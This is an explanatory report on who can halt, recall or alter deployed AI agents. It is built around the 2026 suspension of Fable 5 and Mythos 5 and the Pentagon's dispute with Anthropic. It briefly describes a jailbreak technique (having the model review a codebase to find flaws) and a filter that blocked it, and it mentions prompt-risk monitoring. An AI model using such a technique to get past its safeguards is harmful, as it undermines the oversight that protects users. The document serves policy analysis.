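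Stopping agents suddenly can also cause harm. If the insurer's agent is stopped after sending a payment but before recording it, it may pay the customer twice when it restarts from its last record. When the danger allows, the insurer should stop assigning new claims and let each agent finish its current step. But if files are disappearing, it should cut off access at once and sort out the unfinished work by hand.

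After a halt, the insurer should restart the agents in stages, even if it has returned them to an earlier version. They will face a backlog of claims, some half-finished, and possibly files or notes that the faulty version changed. The earlier version's track record does not cover those conditions, and restarting the whole fleet at once would expose every agent to them before anyone had checked the results.

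## Who can order a change to every deployed agent, and who can refuse it?

An organisation can halt the agents it depends on, but so can the company that supplies their models, sometimes on a government's order. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models for every customer after an order from the US government. Three months earlier the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk, partly because it feared the company might disable or alter its models during a military operation.

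### Powers over hosted, installed and open-weight agents

The power to refuse a change depends mainly on whose computers hold the part being changed. A customer who dislikes a new version of a hosted agent can only stop using the agent. With an installed agent, the customer can refuse a new version of the program but cannot stop the provider from withdrawing the model the program calls. Once someone has downloaded the weights of an open-weight model, its developer has no technical means of altering or recalling that copy.

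| Who | Hosted agent | Installed agent that calls a hosted model | Open-weight model on the organisation's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Can change, reverse or withdraw everything | Can publish program updates; can change or withdraw the model | Can publish new weights, but cannot touch existing copies |
| Marketplace | Can remove plugins and tools it lists | Can block or remove a release, though installed copies may remain | Can stop offering the download |
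| Enterprise administrator | Can cut off access and change the settings the vendor exposes | Can delay, pin, block or reverse program updates | Can make, delay, refuse or reverse any change |
| User | Can stop using it | Can refuse program updates unless the employer's settings prevent it | Has full control only of a copy on their own machine |
| State | Can order the vendor to change or withdraw it for everyone | Can do the same to the model, and order a store to remove the program | Can ban it, but has to enforce the ban on each person who holds a copy |

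A government's control over a deployed model depends on how much control the vendor has. To withdraw a hosted model, a government only has to send one letter to the vendor, but to withdraw an open-weight model, it would have to reach everyone with a copy, including people abroad whom its laws don't bind.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, particularly in cybersecurity. It gave a smaller group access to Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

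At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department imposed the ban through export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. The letter did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But the ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). That night Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, while its other models kept working.

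The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the order to a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. As the company understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read one codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, this turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic doubted that any provider could stop every narrow jailbreak, so it argued that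 applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making it look minor. Officials may have known of something worse. Outside opinion was divided. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own model as a weapon.

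Customers had no time to prepare. Companies with only American staff lost the models too, and some companies may not have known which of their tools used them. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing and fallback settings, and to find out whether a supplier could still send requests to a suspended model. Pinning offered no protection. An agent pinned to Fable 5 by its full name would have had no model, while a Claude Code user on the `best` alias would presumably have moved to an Opus model.

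In late June the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of organisations it had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The administration lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. The fix was a single safety filter that blocked the technique Amazon's researchers had flagged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards first.

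RANE (2026) reported that the restored Fable 5 would now fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. A customer who reconnected an agent on 1 July under the same model name could therefore get answers from Opus 4.8, and had good reason to rerun its regression suite first.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contracts that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused, although Hegseth had threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

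On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then excluded the company from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. The reasons came from a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

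Anthropic replied that it had no such power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the evidence, which the government did not rebut:

- Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or its contractor, and after deployment it cannot access, alter or shut down that model.
- It cannot see what military users ask. The version for national security users records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read them and the monitor cannot intervene.
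- It cannot patch a deployed model. It has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it.

An ordinary customer of a hosted agent has none of these protections. The Pentagon had nearly as much control over Anthropic's closed model as an organisation has over an open-weight one.

The government later changed its argument. At a hearing in May, its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of "red line" restrictions in the software that the military did not know about, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). She also accused Anthropic of demanding "an operational veto". Michael based a similar claim on a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic expected officials to call it in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Anthropic's lawyer denied that the company wanted to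 second-guess military decisions and said it could not alter its tools without the military's permission.

### Two courts, two answers

The cases went to different courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin decided the other case in California.

| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
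|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Whose actions count as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None over deployed models | Training shapes each new version |
| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for criticising the government | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Harmless, because Anthropic could respond later |
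| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had backed away from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only distrust. She did not accept that future models created an emergency, because the Pentagon decides when to deploy each one. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating with Anthropic and were discussing uses for its Mythos model.

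The appeals court took a broader view of control in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Anthropic had also questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

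These incidents look less serious in the California record. In a case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the use in the overseas operation.

Katsas answered the claim that Anthropic had no "kill switch" without relying on either incident. According to the passages in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but it read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function,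 whatever the motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had enforced its limits openly. She also warned that a company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, raises a similar concern about licence terms that vendors disclose openly.

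The two courts disagreed less about the facts than their results suggest. Neither ruling depends on Anthropic being able to switch Claude off remotely in a military system. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could refuse any new model, and Katsas stressed that it could not keep refusing forever. Both are right, because a customer can reject a version it doesn't want but can't make the vendor train the one it does. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer said it was free to do. Whether it also justifies treating the vendor as a security threat depends on how broadly Congress meant "manipulate".

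On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Until it does, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, although the California court has set aside the other exclusion.

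### Recall

Central control lets a provider withdraw a dangerous model from everyone at once. Suppose testers discover that a model will help almost anyone break into a hospital's computers. The provider can remove the model the same day if it runs on the provider's servers, but if the weights are open, attackers can keep their copies and remove any safeguards.

The June suspension is good evidence that recall can be fast. Anthropic received the letter in the early evening and had disabled both models by about midnight, although it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. But there is little reason to think the recall made anyone safer. A recall works best when no equally capable model is available elsewhere, and Anthropic said other public models could do the same things. If that was right, an attacker could have switched to one of those. Meanwhile, people who used Fable 5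 to find and repair flaws lost it for more than two weeks.

The filter that ended the suspension also depended on central control, since Anthropic could apply it to every copy. This is a better argument for the power to make small repairs than for the power to recall. However, the filter first had to be designed and reviewed, and if the danger had been as serious as officials apparently feared, leaving the model online for those 18 days could have been much worse than suspending it.

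The Pentagon's arrangement isolated models on classified networks so that Anthropic could not shut them down against the military's wishes. That isolation also prevents Anthropic from recalling a faulty model. If it discovered a dangerous fault in one, it could only warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement.

### A single point of failure

Central control also means that one bad decision reaches everyone. The June order targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic's only quick way to comply was to turn the models off, so Americans lost access too. A vendor that could restrict a model by account, country or task could comply with such an order without cutting off other customers. However, it would have to collect more information about its customers, and it could also discriminate between them more precisely.

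Anyone who can pressure the vendor gains some of its control over deployed agents. Pressure worked in only one of the two cases, and customers had no say in either. In February, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions and accepted the loss of government business, so a threat was not enough to force a change. In June, it disagreed with the order but obeyed within hours because the order had legal force.

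The state can also be a customer that fears its vendor's power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A hospital could make the same complaint about an agent that might start refusing work after an update, but unlike the state, it can't ban its vendor from a whole market.

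For abuse by people inside a vendor, the evidence is thinner. None of these cases involves a rogue employee who changed a fleet. Some customers have accused Anthropic itself of misusing its position:

- In June 2026 Anthropic retreated from a policy that, according to the headline of Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, had "sabotaged" researchers.
- Later that month users complained that Claude Code contained a mechanism that appeared to flag people in China, or with ties to Chinese AI companies, from signs such as their time zone. One feared that the same method could later serve for sabotage or theft of data (Wright (2026), in *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier*, quotes the post).
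- In November developers accused Anthropic of interfering with competing AI projects, as Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reported.

The November accusation is unproven, and the fear of sabotage through Claude Code was speculation. But users could find the mechanism because Claude Code runs on their own computers. They could not have inspected an equivalent check on Anthropic's servers.

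### Safeguards and their cost in speed

Advance notice of a change gives customers time to object or switch. It can also give people a chance to correct mistakes. Lin found that the Pentagon's assessment rested on a misunderstanding of Anthropic's technology, which the company could easily have cleared up if anyone had asked. But a dangerous model stays in use during the notice period, and attackers may read the notice too. Under the illustrative exploitation rates used earlier for holding periods, the chance of an attack during a day's notice would be about 1% at the lower rate and nearly 10% at the higher one.

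The 2018 supply chain law normally requires an agency to notify the supplier and let it respond, but the agency may delay both for an urgent security reason. The exception makes sense only if somebody checks the claim of urgency. The D.C. Circuit treated any error in skipping notice as harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to persuade the Secretary. This ruling gives agencies little reason to notify suppliers first in future cases.

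**Logs of changes.** Keeping a log takes a vendor almost no time, because it can record each change as it makes it. To be useful to customers, an entry should state the kind of change, when it was made, who ordered it, and which models and features it affected. A description of a new safety filter may help attackers get around it, so the vendor could publish the technical details a few weeks later. Claude Code's users would have learned from a log about the mechanism that flagged some of them, if Anthropic had been willing to list it, but a log would not have kept Fable 5 running.

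The Pentagon's right to test and approve every new Claude model is the strongest protection in these cases against an unwanted change. It is also the slowest, because even repairs must wait for testing. A hosted service with thousands of customers cannot easily run a separate version for each one. It could still let customers approve new models and tools, while keeping the right to add an emergency filter without their approval. Customers would then have to trust the vendor not to call ordinary changes emergencies.

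Requiring two people to approve a release protects against one stolen or misused account, but does little against a government order or a decision by the company's leadership. In those cases, the second approval has to come from outside, such as from a court or an independent technical body. The law behind the California case required Hegseth to consult other officials, explain in writing why less intrusive measures would not work, and inform Congress. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors, so a written requirement to split authority is not enough.

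Waiting for a judge could take days. A reasonable compromise would let one authority suspend a model immediately, but the suspension would end after perhaps three days unless a second authority confirmed it on published evidence. The June suspension would have needed confirmation by 15 June. A change that makes an agent do something new should need approval from both authorities before it takes effect, since delaying it usually does less harm than delaying a suspension.

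**Contract terms.** Customers can ask a vendor to promise notice, a minimum period of access, help moving to another model, and a refund if a model becomes unavailable. These promises delay an emergency change only if they require the vendor to wait. A contract cannot authorise a vendor to ignore the law, so no contract would have kept Fable 5 available to foreign nationals in June. It might, however, have stated whether American customers could expect to keep access.

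A **fallback model** is the only one of these safeguards that keeps the work going after a recall. It doesn't delay the vendor, because the customer prepares it beforehand. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company may need to repeat its validation and check its promises to customers before moving work to another model. An insurer that leaves this until a recall has to either stop its claims agent or run it on an untested model.

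The choice of fallback depends on what might fail. Opus 4.8 was an adequate fallback in June, when the order covered two models. It would not have helped a federal agency in February, when the President's order covered everything Anthropic made. Some agencies cut off access within days, while the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. An organisation that needs protection against losing all of one company's models should test its most important tasks on another company's model, or on an open-weight model it can run itself, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the main agent.
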